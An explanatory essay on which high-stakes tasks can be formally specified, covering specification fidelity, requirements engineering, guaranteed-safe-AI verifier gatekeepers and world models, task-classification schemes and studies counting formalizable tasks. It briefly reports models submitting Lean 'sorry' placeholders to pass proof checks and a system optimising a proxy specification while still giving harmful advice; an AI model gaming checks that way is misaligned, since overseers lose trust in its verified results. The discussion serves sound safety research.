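# Which High-Stakes Tasks Can Be Formally Specified

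## What a formal specification is and what it leaves out

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of which outputs or behaviours are acceptable, precise enough for a machine to check. Engineers have written them for microprocessors, operating-system kernels and cryptographic libraries. Once a task has one, a program can check any answer against it, so nobody needs to trust whoever or whatever produced the answer. This is attractive for work that people give to AI systems whose inner workings they cannot inspect. But it only helps if someone can write the specification, which is much easier for some high-stakes tasks than for others. The rules of a railway timetable can be translated into mathematics without much loss, but it is much less clear how to specify "advise the government well".

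The requirement is what people want from a task, usually stated in ordinary language. A task is formalizable if a formal specification can capture its requirement, or a stated part of it, to the satisfaction of the people who will rely on it. Fidelity is how well the specification captures the requirement, and it can be a problem even in very small examples.

### Sorting a list

*Djinnlang* (2026) presents a programming language in which users write specifications and a language model writes the code. The paper calls sorting the canonical example for any specification language. For example, the requirement might be "sort this list", where the list is 3, 1, 2.

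Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it. Any ordered list meets this requirement, whatever the input. A program could therefore meet it by always returning the empty list, which has no numbers to be out of order. Some real specifications have the same flaw. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checkable proofs that the programs met them. They inspected a sample and found a handful of specifications that had trivial solutions. Some had lost content when a language model translated them from one programming language to another, and others were already incomplete when people first wrote them.

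The repair is to require also that the output be a permutation of the input, meaning the same numbers, possibly in a different order. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) states this in Rocq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. In lightly simplified notation, a function f is a sorting algorithm if

for every list l: permutation(f(l), l) and IsSorted(f(l)).

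Even "permutation" needs a careful definition. According to the paper, two lists without repeated elements are permutations of each other if they contain the same elements. But under that definition, 1, 2 would be an acceptable output for the input 2, 1, 1. A definition that covers all lists must require each number to occur equally often in both.

The repaired version still doesn't restrict the method or the speed, so a program could satisfy it even if it took a century to sort three numbers. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a specification in this sense as a proposition about input and output only, with a precondition that the input must satisfy and a postcondition that relates the output to the input.

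A checker is a small trusted program that accepts or rejects an output against a formal specification. For sorting, it can check the order in one pass through the list. To help it check that the output is a permutation of the input, the sorting program can supply extra data, called a certificate. If the input is 3, 1, 2, the program returns the answer 1, 2, 3 along with the positions 2, 3, 1, which show where each number in the answer came from in the input. The checker looks up each position, confirms that the numbers match, and confirms that every position appears exactly once. A certificate saves little work for sorting, but for harder problems it can make checking an answer take far less computation than finding one.

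A checker is sound if everything it accepts meets the specification. Soundness does not protect against low fidelity, so a sound checker that uses the faulty first specification will still accept the empty list.

### From requirement to real effect

Meeting a requirement through a formal specification involves three steps, each of which can fail separately. People turn the requirement into a specification, a checker compares outputs with the specification, and the accepted output then has some effect in the world.

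A specification can misstate a requirement by being too weak, so that wrong answers pass, or too strong, so that right answers fail. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a program that must find the leftmost position of a given number in an ordered list, or return −1 if the number is absent. A specification that accepts any position where the number occurs is too weak. One that never allows −1 is too strong, and so is one that requires strictly increasing input, because it excludes valid lists with repeated numbers.

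They then measured how well language models do at autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary language into a formal language. They used 581 programming competition problems, with test cases that included inputs human competitors had devised to break each other's solutions. The best of six models wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models did so on 51% to 58%. Models often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. Using a language model as judge would have missed 26% of the failures. Passing every test is still only evidence that a specification is faithful to the problem. Nobody can prove that a formal statement matches an informal intention, because the proof would need a formal statement of that intention.

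The checker can also fail. A bug or a loophole may let a false proof through. For example, Lean, another proof-checking language, has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen the models' submissions for such tricks before counting them as successes. Keeping the checker small helps because people can read all of it.

The last link, from accepted output to real effect, hardly matters for sorting, where the output is the whole point. It matters a great deal for machines that act on physical things. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the standard account of it in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), a paper which, in Zave's own description, shows that for requirements the environment is the only thing that counts. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page reproduces their definitions. A requirement describes the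 surroundings as the customer would like them to be. Domain knowledge describes the surroundings as they are, with or without the machine. A specification is something a builder can implement directly, and it meets the requirement only together with the domain knowledge. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation as

E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the facts about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows by logic from E and S, with no further knowledge of the world.

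*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a zoo turnstile. The requirement is that nobody enters without paying or, formally, that entries never outnumber coins. The computer controls a lock and can register coins and pushes on the barrier, but it cannot detect an entry or make anyone pay. It can still enforce the rule because of how the turnstile works: a visitor must push before entering, the next visitor cannot push until the last one is in, and nobody can push a locked barrier. The computer therefore needs only to keep the barrier locked unless coins outnumber pushes, and to lock it again quickly enough. The zoo also wants everyone who has paid to be able to enter, but the computer cannot guarantee this, because something outside its control, such as a police cordon, might block the way. Jackson and Zave replace this requirement with a weaker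 one, that the machine itself not prevent entry.

If a supposed fact in E is false, the system can fail even if every proof is valid. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives the example of reverse thrust on an aircraft, which should work only when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The software cannot sense this, but it can sense pulses from the wheels, so the specification enables reverse thrust exactly when the pulses are on. This assumes that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer did not register the landing, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The aircraft overshot the runway and caught fire, and two people died. There were other causes, but the assumption about the wheels was wrong, and checking the software against its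 specification would not have exposed the error.

A term can also fail to match the thing it stands for. Jackson cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. He recommends writing down, for every basic term, how to recognise the thing in the world, though he grants that such rules are never perfect. Any error in them limits how far anyone can trust the conclusion.

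Easterbrook says that whether a program meets its specification is an objective question, which a machine can settle. The same is true of whether the specification and the assumed facts yield the requirement, if someone writes everything down precisely enough. Whether the engineers found all the relevant requirements and facts remains a matter of judgement. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion piece in a computing journal, locates much of the trouble in this judgement. It argues that errors turn up in specifications at least as often as in the code, and that even formally verified software can contain alarming bugs.

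### Partial specifications and practical limits

The repaired specification of sorting is full with respect to the output, since it allows only the correct one. Many useful specifications are partial, stating only some of the requirements, such as conditions a reactor must never enter. *SpecRL* (2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification allows any sufficiently large number. This is wrong as a full specification of "maximum", though as a partial one it correctly, and perhaps usefully, guarantees that the result is never too low. The danger is mistaking a partial specification for a full one. A verifier does not warn of this mistake, because it checks whether the code meets the specification, not whether the specification rules out every wrong answer.

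A specification also does not guarantee that anyone can meet it or prove that they have. Jackson imagines a lift whose owner wants it to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This requirement is easy to write in logic, but no computer attached to ordinary lift equipment can meet it, because buttons and floor sensors do not detect who pressed what or who left.

In other cases the obstacle is proving that a program meets its specification. In 2025 tests by Bursuc and colleagues, every task came with a formal specification, yet the models produced a verified program for only 27% of the tasks in Lean and 44% in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. They succeeded on 82% in Dafny, a language that automates more of the proving. Models are improving quickly at this kind of work. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate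 rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Better provers do not help with the lift, however, or make a bad specification more faithful.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the gatekeeper

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals to use an AI system's outputs only after proving that they are safe, so what can be formally specified matters for safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the approach by three components. A world model is a mathematical description of the environment that can be used to work out the effects of a given output. A safety specification describes, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system satisfies the safety specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

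The arrangement resembles Jackson's formula, with the world model in place of E and the safety specification in place of R. The sorting example needed no world model because its specification covered only input and output. A specification that covers consequences, such as whether anyone comes to harm, needs a world model to connect the output to those consequences.

In operation, the verifier acts as a gatekeeper between the AI system and the world, letting through only outputs with a valid proof. The AI system can remain a black box and can even write the proof itself, since proofs are hard to find but easy to check. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof, so people need to understand only those lines.

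The gatekeeper can enforce only what someone can specify. Dalrymple and colleagues think a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials is within reach, as is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They acknowledge that a chatbot that must never give harmful advice is difficult. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the circumstances, and people disagree about what harm is. Someone could specify something easier to measure instead, but a capable system that optimises for the substitute may satisfy it while still giving harmful advice.

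The world model looks like an even taller order, since no model matches the world exactly. It does not have to. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the programme by a co-author of the original paper, relies on sound overapproximation and explains it with a temperature. Suppose the model asserts only that the temperature will stay below 50. It leaves open whether the value will be 20 or 49, and the assertion is true in either case. If the safety specification forbids anything above 60, the loose bound is all the proof needs. In general the argument has the form

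what can really happen ⊆ what the model allows ⊆ what is safe

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The verifier proves the right-hand part. The left-hand part is the soundness of the world model, meaning that whatever the model asserts is true, and that is a claim about the world which rests on evidence. If the temperature can in fact reach 65, the proof is worthless.

A loose model can also lead the gatekeeper to reject harmless plans. If the specification forbids temperatures above 40 and the model guarantees only a temperature below 50, the model can't be used to prove that a plan meets the specification, even if the real temperature never passes 35. The problem is worse when people are involved. Other drivers could do almost anything, and if the model allows for all of it, nearly every journey will include a possible crash.

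Small chances of error in the model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and the plan has a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 37%. This is one reason proponents want to verify short stretches at a time. They also want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup controller that takes over when the two diverge.

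People disagree about how much of the danger from AI such a gatekeeper could cover, and the answer depends partly on which tasks people can specify. The candidates range from scheduling, routing and power dispatch to policy advice, strategy, persuasion and choosing what to research next. In between are the control of vehicles and aircraft, financial contracts written as code, and scientific research.

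## Schemes for sorting tasks by how far they can be specified

People were trying to sort tasks like these long before anyone proposed gatekeepers for AI. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wanted to know whether computers would need new kinds of methods for problems that nobody had stated precisely. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six features that people had proposed as marks of a well-structured problem:

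- There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
- The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state it might reach or consider on the way.
- It can represent the moves between those states.
- It can represent anything it might learn about the problem.
- If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the solver's description of what its actions do is completely accurate.
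- All of this takes a practicable amount of computing.

The more of these a problem has, the better structured it is. The test in the first line is roughly a formal specification with a checker, and the accurate description in the fifth is a perfect world model. Most of the others concern the search for a solution, which affects how tasks are classified. Proving a theorem in formal logic has a definite test, because a program can check any proof, and it requires no model of the outside world. Yet Simon hesitated to call it well structured, because a good prover may bring in an analogy, or a new way of representing the problem, that nobody supplied at the start. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to check the answer, and for that purpose theorem proving is about as formalizable as a task can be.

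Chess poses a different difficulty. The rules define the best move in principle, but no computer can work it out in a practical amount of time. Chess programs instead look for the move that scores highest on a formula that estimates how good a position is. This formula is a less faithful specification than the rules, so a checker could confirm that a move has the highest score, but the move might still lose the game.

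Designing a house has almost none of the six features. The architect starts with no definite test of a good design, and no list of possible materials could be complete, because people have built with materials as unlikely as ice. Even scale models predict the finished building imperfectly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and New York's air changed the colour of the Seagram Building. But architects divide the house into a floor plan and a structure, then the structure into supports, roofing and utilities, and so on, until they reach problems such as designing a heating system that keeps the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. An engineer can state that problem precisely and check the answer. Simon found the same pattern in an old account of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which about fourteen departments each had a fairly well-structured piece of the work.

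Simon concluded that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that problems become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. This is convincing for the parts of a problem but less reassuring for the whole, because on his own account a later decision can violate a requirement that the design met earlier, and the architect may not notice. The architect may also never think of some requirements. Checking each part against its own specification would catch neither mistake.

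### Programs that change the world they model

Meir Lehman, who studied how software changes over its lifetime, sorted programs instead of problems. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) gives the three definitions from his 1980 paper. A specification formally defines what an S-type program does, such as finding the lowest common multiple of two numbers. A P-type program solves a problem that people may be able to state precisely, but the solution has to approximate the real world, as in weather forecasting. An E-type program mechanises a human or social activity and is embedded in the real world.

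Lehman sorts programs by what counts as success. According to *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a commentary on his paper, the programmer of an S-type program need only solve the problem as stated. If a P-type program gives disappointing results, the programmer has to change it, even though the problem is the same. An E-type program can also cause the changes that make it out of date. For example, a navigation app may send so many drivers down a quiet road that the road is no longer quiet. The app could be useless even with a valid proof that it always finds the fastest route given this morning's traffic. Lehman also allowed that a program could break its specification but still satisfy its users.

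Like Simon, Lehman thought that people could always divide a large system further, until every module could be an S-type program. He added that they may treat those modules as complete and correct only temporarily, because the world around them keeps changing.

Lehman's scheme has trouble with operating-system kernels. Small kernels are among the great successes of formal verification, but the scheme suggests that proofs about them will have little value, because kernels run on machines that people use for ever-changing purposes and so seem to be E-type. Evidently, a system can be part of a changing world and still have a specification that stays the same.

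### Difficult and merely expensive

*Specifications Don't Exist*, by Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, lists five features that the most useful formal specifications tend to have. They are mathematically clean, so they can be written using a fairly simple set of mathematical notions. They are easy to reason about. They are encapsulated, which means the system has a definite edge and the specification covers only what crosses it. Designers and users broadly agree that the system should match them. They also stay much the same when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small kernels naturally have specifications like this, and they are the best-known successes of formal verification.

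Dodds separates tasks that are difficult from tasks that are merely expensive. He imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless it produces a formally verified version of the GCC compiler within a year. He bets that this would cost less than a run of Marvel films, which he puts at $2.2–2.4 billion, because people have already verified a compiler and know how to do it. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser, money would not be enough, because nobody can formally specify what a web browser is.

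Dodds's main example is the PDF file, which is hard to specify even though it has a well-maintained standard, a huge supply of examples and many programs that can read it. People blame the program when a file won't open, so every program tries to repair faulty files. Each does it slightly differently, so two programs can interpret the same file in different ways. In a large collection, some files clearly follow the standard and some are clearly malicious, but Dodds says nobody can tell whether the majority are good or bad. Galois spent several years trying to formalize PDF in a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, and built a new language for the purpose. The resulting specification matched neither what real PDF programs do nor what the team thought they should do.

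The kind of task is a poor guide by itself to whether the task can be specified. Reading a PDF is a parsing task, and Dodds lists parsers among naturally formalizable systems, but users have not agreed on what a PDF parser should do. A committee could publish a precise definition, but the files already in circulation would not follow it, and PDF software would still open them. Two parsers can be equally simple mathematically, yet only one may be possible to specify, because its users have agreed on what they want.

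The claim that specifications don't exist is also about full specifications. A component of the programming language Rust guarantees that a program will not have memory errors. Freedom from memory errors is a partial specification, and it applies equally to a browser and a calculator.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade safety specifications instead of tasks, on a scale from Level 0 to Level 7, so one task can have specifications at different levels. For example, a machine can easily check that a chatbot never prints any password on a given list, but a rule against harmful advice is hard to write for the same chatbot.

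### Sorting the steps of an engineering job

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, October 2026) goes further and sorts the individual steps of a job into five types, according to whether AI should take part and, if so, what justifies relying on the result. The last column of the table counts the steps of each type in a worked example, the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing.

| Type | How the step gets done | What this guarantees | Steps in the wing example |
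|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI produces the output, and a deterministic checker admits or rejects it | Every admitted output meets the approved specification | 1 |
| B | AI produces the output, and a gate tested on a sample admits or rejects it | The error rate among admitted outputs is very likely below a stated limit | 0 |
| C | An authorised person decides, using AI advice or reviewing an AI draft | Someone with authority made the decision and recorded it | 10 |
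| D | An established tool does the work, and AI would add nothing of value | The output came from that tool | 6 |
| E | AI takes no part, usually because people do the work | No AI output went into the result | 0 |

Type A works like the gatekeeper in guaranteed safe AI. In lightly simplified notation, its guarantee is

admitted(i, o) ⇒ S(i, o)

where i is the input, o is the AI's output, S is the approved specification, and ⇒ means "implies". This holds for every single output, however unreliable the AI is, provided that the checker is sound and the input is valid. It does not ensure that the checker admits anything at all, so each step also needs a fallback. And it concerns S, which may differ from what the engineers really need. Tan treats the approval of a specification as a decision that someone makes and records, which proves nothing about its fidelity.

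Type B is for steps where a specification exists but nobody can check every output against it, for instance because each check needs an expert. Experts check a sample instead. To be 95% confident that the error rate among admitted outputs is at most 1%, they need to examine 299 independent admitted outputs and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance that all 299 were correct would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. For a limit of 0.1%, they need 2,995. In general, the number is about ln(1/δ)/α, where α is the error limit and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong.

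These numbers are for the simplest case, in which the gate is fixed in advance and no errors turn up. They count only admitted outputs, so if the gate admits half of all outputs, the whole sample has to be about twice as large. Tan also requires the gate to admit some minimum share of outputs, since a gate that rejects everything never admits an error. The result applies only to the version of the AI system that produced the sample, so a new version may need a new sample.

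One-off decisions cannot use this route, because the calculation needs a sample from a population of similar cases and they have no such population. Tan declines to use subjective probabilities instead. Agreement among several AI models is not enough either, because models tend to make the same mistakes. A one-off decision can still be Type A if someone writes a specification and builds a checker for it. Otherwise, a person has to judge any answer AI drafts.

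Tan also works out when a gate of Type A improves on the existing process. If people handle the rejected cases as well as they would have done before, the improvement is

P × (q − γ)

where P is the share of cases that the gate admits, q is the error rate of the existing process on those same cases, and γ is the share of admitted outputs that meet the specification but not the requirement. Suppose the gate admits 80% of cases, the old process would have got 5% of those wrong, and the specification misses a real fault in 2%. The share of good results then rises by 2.4 percentage points. If the specification missed a fault in 6%, results would get worse, although the checker would never have made a mistake. Like Type B, this calculation needs a recurring population.

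### The wing spar

The worked example concerns a wing spar, the main beam that runs along a wing. Tan divided the analysis of a 2.4-metre segment into 17 steps. Only one, writing the program that generates the spar's shape, was Type A. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the program, and a checker measured the resulting shape, including the position and radius of each hole to within a thousandth of a millimetre. Before the run, Tan had tested the checker on 15 deliberately spoiled shapes, including one with a hole shifted by a millimetre, and it rejected them all. The AI's first attempt passed all 23 checks. The specification did not cover whether the shape suited the analysis, so Tan judged that separately, as a Type C step.

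Established tools did the six Type D steps, which included solving the equations and comparing the computed stresses with the permitted limits. The comparison is completely formal, but it is the whole step, so an AI has nothing to contribute. The types therefore don't correspond to how formalizable a step is. Of the ten Type C steps, four involved accepting or rejecting AI drafts, including a draft of the acceptance criteria. In the other six, AI gave advice and Tan made the judgement. No step was Type B, because the study was done only once.

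The run exposed a flaw in the specification. Programs of this kind divide a structure into small elements, and engineers trust a computed stress once it stops changing as the elements get smaller. Tan's criteria allowed a change of 5% and excluded the area around the clamped end of the spar, where a misleading peak was likely. But the highest remaining stress was at the opposite end, where the load entered, and it rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals when the elements were made smaller. Tan had approved the criteria before the run, and nobody had foreseen this peak. The stress was still well below the permitted limit of 469 megapascals, so the spar would have passed if the criteria had covered only the size of the stress. Because they also required the stress to settle, the evaluation program returned "not converged", and the question went to human judgement.

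### What a checker cannot settle

Even with a perfect specification, a checker may be unable to settle every case. Suppose a program searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The rule "never perform the forbidden action" is clear, but the program obeys it only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true. Pérez-Acle (2026) uses this example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* to introduce a limit that would remain even if mathematicians settled the conjecture.

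The argument goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose every safe program had a certificate that a machine could check, and no unsafe program had one. For any program M, a second program could run M and perform the forbidden action as soon as M stops. This second program would be safe exactly when M never stops. A procedure could then run M while searching all possible certificates for one that proves the second program safe. Eventually either M would stop or the search would find a certificate, so the procedure would always determine whether M stops, which Turing proved impossible. Therefore, any system of machine-checkable certificates that gives none to unsafe programs must also leave some safe programs without one.

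Pérez-Acle compares three rules. The first is a prohibition. A gatekeeper can confirm a violation by running the program until it occurs, but no method can clear every program that complies. The second is that a published report must not depend on a secret. No method can confirm every violation of this rule, and none can confirm every case of compliance, because two versions of the report that match so far may differ later, and one that seems to have stopped short may only be slow. The third, a duty to answer every request eventually, has the same problem, because a program that answers one request may not answer the next, and a missing answer may still come. Longer rulebooks cover more programs, but any n-bit rulebook that makes no mistakes leaves out some compliant program of about n bits.

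A time limit removes the difficulty in principle. If the rule covers only a program's first hour, the gatekeeper can run the program for an hour and see whether it breaks the rule. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take nearly the whole hour for some programs.

This does much less damage to guaranteed safe AI than it may seem, because a gatekeeper need not reach a verdict on every program. Pérez-Acle shows that it can use a checkable list that includes every program it must admit, excludes every program it must refuse, and may include or exclude any of the others. The gatekeeper that Dalrymple and colleagues describe rejects anything submitted without a proof, so undecidability makes it reject some safe programs but does not make it admit unsafe ones. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction was not typical of them.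 It requires a program designed to cause it, and the gatekeeper would reject such a program if an AI submitted it without a proof.

### A vaccine rollout under three schemes

Outside software, deciding what people want is usually harder than proving they have got it. For example, a government planning a vaccine rollout must decide who goes first, deliver the doses, book appointments and remind people to come.

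By Simon's criteria, the plan as a whole is ill structured. There is no definite test of whether it should prevent the most deaths or the most infections, and no model predicts exactly how an epidemic will respond. (Planning theorists call problems like this "wicked".) But Simon would expect it to break into well-structured parts. The delivery schedule is one. For every clinic and every day, it must satisfy

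stock + delivery ≤ refrigerator capacity

and the deliveries must not add up to more than the supply. A machine can check this in an instant.

Lehman would call the software that runs the rollout E-type, because it changes what it models. If one district gets more doses, people travel there from the next, and the demand figures used to set the schedule are soon wrong. The module that checks refrigerator capacity is S-type for now. Simon's account suggests that planners can solve the parts and put them together, while Lehman's suggests that they will be rewriting the parts for as long as the rollout lasts.

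Tan's scheme does not classify the plan as a whole, and it can classify the delivery schedule in three ways, even though the mathematics of the schedule stays the same. The schedule is Type A if an AI draws it up and someone has built the checker. It is Type C if nobody has built a checker, or if the law requires an official to make the decision. It is Type D if the ministry already has software that does the job and AI would not improve on it. Reminder messages could be Type B, since there are thousands of similar ones and staff can check a sample against a list of required details.

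The schemes differ most on the order of priority. If the ministry decides that people over 80 go first, a program can check every booking against that rule. For Simon, this decision turns an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one. Under Tan's scheme, the checking can be automatic, but choosing the rule is Type C and stays with an authorised official, however precise the rule is. Lehman would ask what happens when too few people over 80 come forward and doses begin to expire.

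All three answers are reasonable, and we can't use the example to choose between them because they address different questions. Simon asks how hard a problem is to state and solve, Lehman asks whether the statement will last, and Tan asks who or what should accept the result.

These arguments also can't establish how many tasks belong in each class. Simon picked his examples to make a point. Dodds, who has long experience with clients, calls naturally specifiable systems a tiny niche but did not count them. Tan did count, but one person designed the scheme, divided up the job and classified the steps, and Tan accepts that a different division might give a different result. Someone who splits the logistics of a rollout into nine steps and counts setting the order of priority as a tenth can report that 90% of the work is formalizable, even if the tenth step matters more than the other nine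 together.

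## Studies that count which tasks and requirements can be formalized

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the tasks in an economy could be formally specified. The widest survey that comes close is *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), which scored 17,951 tasks from 894 occupations in O\*NET, a database of what American jobs involve. The scores measure how feasible it would be to train a language model on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and receives a reward for good attempts. The results bear on specification because this training requires a way to grade the attempts.

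A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the tasks. It first gave a zero to every task it classified as needing a physical body, which was 43.9% of tasks. It then scored each remaining task on eight dimensions, using whole numbers from 1 to 10.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Task variability | Every instance of the task is much the same | 4.4 |
| Verification | A program can check the result | 5.2 |
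| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 5.4 |
| Simulability | A computer can imitate the setting cheaply | 5.6 |
| Observability | All the relevant information is in digital form | 5.8 |
| Feedback | Signals about performance are frequent and specific | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Software can do the work without a graphical interface | 6.6 |
| Output tangibility | The task leaves a product that someone can inspect | 6.6 |

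The score for a task is

100 × (S − 1) / 9

where S is the average of its eight numbers, so all ones give 0 and all tens give 100. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by how important O\*NET rates each task to the job.

Data entry keyers had the highest score, 76. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, scored zero. Air traffic controllers and the operators of power plants and nuclear reactors scored above the median. Their work has verifiable outcomes and a limited set of possible actions, and instruments give them immediate feedback. Chief executives scored below the median, which Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink attribute to subjective criteria for success and a setting that is hard to simulate.

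They also matched the scores to 94.5 million jobs from online professional profiles. The average score was 37.0 for entry-level jobs, 42.9 for mid-level jobs and 34.2 for executives, the lowest of seven levels. This is at most a hint that high-stakes decisions are harder to specify, because the gaps are small and each job receives its occupation's score. A junior and a senior accountant, for example, count as equally trainable.

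### Why trainability is only a proxy

Verification is one of eight equally weighted dimensions, so a task that is hard to verify can have a higher index than one that is easy to verify. A task that scores 1 for verification and 7 on everything else averages 6.25, which gives an index of 58. A task that scores 10 for verification, because a program can check every answer, but 4 on everything else has an index of 42. Proving theorems might resemble the second task, since every theorem is different and a proof can involve a long chain of decisions. Such reversals are probably uncommon, because most of the dimensions rise and fall together.

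Even the verification score is generous, because the scoring model was instructed to take account of AI judges and of rubrics that break a subjective task into criteria. A 10 was reserved for tasks that a program can check fully deterministically, the closest thing in the study to a formal specification. Three-quarters of the tasks that don't require a physical body scored 7 or less. This figure is more useful here than the index itself, and it suggests that complete machine checking is unusual even in office work.

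Scoring physical tasks as zero causes a different problem. A stonemason scores zero because the work needs hands, but "this wall must be vertical to within five millimetres" is a good formal specification once someone has measured the wall. The zeros also pull down the median, which rises from 28.9 to 56.4 when physical tasks are excluded. Some counselling occupations therefore score 5 to 7 points above the median, at about 35, although the study itself uses success in therapy as an example of something professionals dispute. The zeros probably also explain part of the seniority result, since many entry-level jobs are manual, whereas executives score low for other reasons.

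In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) present a theory that distinguishes the cost of automating a task from the cost of verifying the result. They expect the cost of automation to fall much faster, leaving a group of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive for people to check. They do not count these tasks, and they use "verification" to mean checking by people, not by a program. But if they are right, trainability will become a worse guide to checkability as AI improves.

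Two other language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, ranked the occupations in nearly the same order as Gemini, with correlations of about 0.97, so the result does not depend on one model. The scores could still be wrong, because the models may all make the same mistakes about what a chief executive does. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet compared the index with what firms automate.

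### Requirements that engineers have already written

A more direct method is to collect real requirements and try to translate them into formal logic. Researchers have found that the same few forms recur. In 1999 Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published specification patterns, such as "whenever P happens, Q follows", which engineers could fill in without learning the underlying logic. Others later added patterns for deadlines and probabilities.

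NASA's requirements tool, FRET, goes a step further and lets engineers write in restricted English, which it translates into logic. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, extended it to requirements that involve chance. One of their examples concerns a system that must notice when something is in the way on a runway. In lightly simplified notation, it becomes

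always (incursion ⇒ P>0.9999 [detected within 10 time steps])

This means that whenever there is an incursion, the probability of detecting it within ten time steps must be above 99.99%.

They gathered 391 requirements: 133 from an earlier collection drawn from transport and defence, 199 from papers that cite that collection, 38 from a public benchmark, and 21 from an aviation company's work on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing. The extended tool could express 334 of them (about 85%). Five templates covered 69.8% of those 334, which supports the older observation that requirements take recurring forms.

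Before counting, Mavridou and colleagues excluded every requirement they could not express in their target logic, so all 391 were formalizable by construction. The 85% therefore measures how much of that logic the restricted English can express, not the share of requirements that can be formalized. For example, the tool failed on a requirement that a network of queues have less than a 10% chance of filling up between time 0.5 and time 2. The logic can easily express this requirement, but the tool has no way to write a time window that starts later than zero.

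The aviation requirements also look different from the rest. The tool could express all 21, but only three fit the five common templates. A third of the 21 applied only in a particular mode of operation, such as automatic take-off, a restriction that is rare in the published collections. Industrial requirements may well be more varied than those collections, although 21 from one company is a small sample.

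Checking that the 21 translations meant what the company intended took about 30 hours of discussion over several months. In English, one requirement is for detection with a probability "greater than 0.99%", which literally sets the threshold below one in a hundred. The formal version requires more than 99.99%, which is presumably what the engineers meant, but a program could not have inferred that from the English sentence alone.

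### The medical-device audit

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, looked for this kind of problem in 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. They had a language model independently translate each requirement into logic five times. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true together, then checked whether the five versions were equivalent. If two were not, it produced a specific situation in which one was true and the other false.

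The translations disagreed for 12 of the 64 requirements (19%). One requirement set a threshold for detecting air at flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the next set another for "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. The model then rewrote the 12 requirements, using the solver's examples, until all the translations agreed. But agreement shows only that the model interprets the new wording consistently, and all five translations can share the same misreading. An engineer still has to decide which threshold should apply at 200 mL/min.

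The audit flagged two more requirements as redundant. The first is that the machine must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the venous line falls below a limit. The second is that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If both hold, the alarm can never go off. Hall and Eiers rightly treat this as a reason for an engineer to review the requirements. Jackson's distinction between how the world is and how the customer would like it to be matters here. If the second requirement is something the machine is meant to achieve, and not a fact about patients, the alarm is needed for when the machine fails.

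The model produced a formula for each of the 64 requirements and for each of the 144 in a second set, for a pump that delivers painkillers. These counts overstate how much of the requirements' meaning it captured, because the logic describes the machine at a single moment. For example, a requirement that the blood pump "stops and remains stopped" becomes a statement about its current state. Hall and Eiers don't claim to have directly measured how faithfully the formulas match the requirements.

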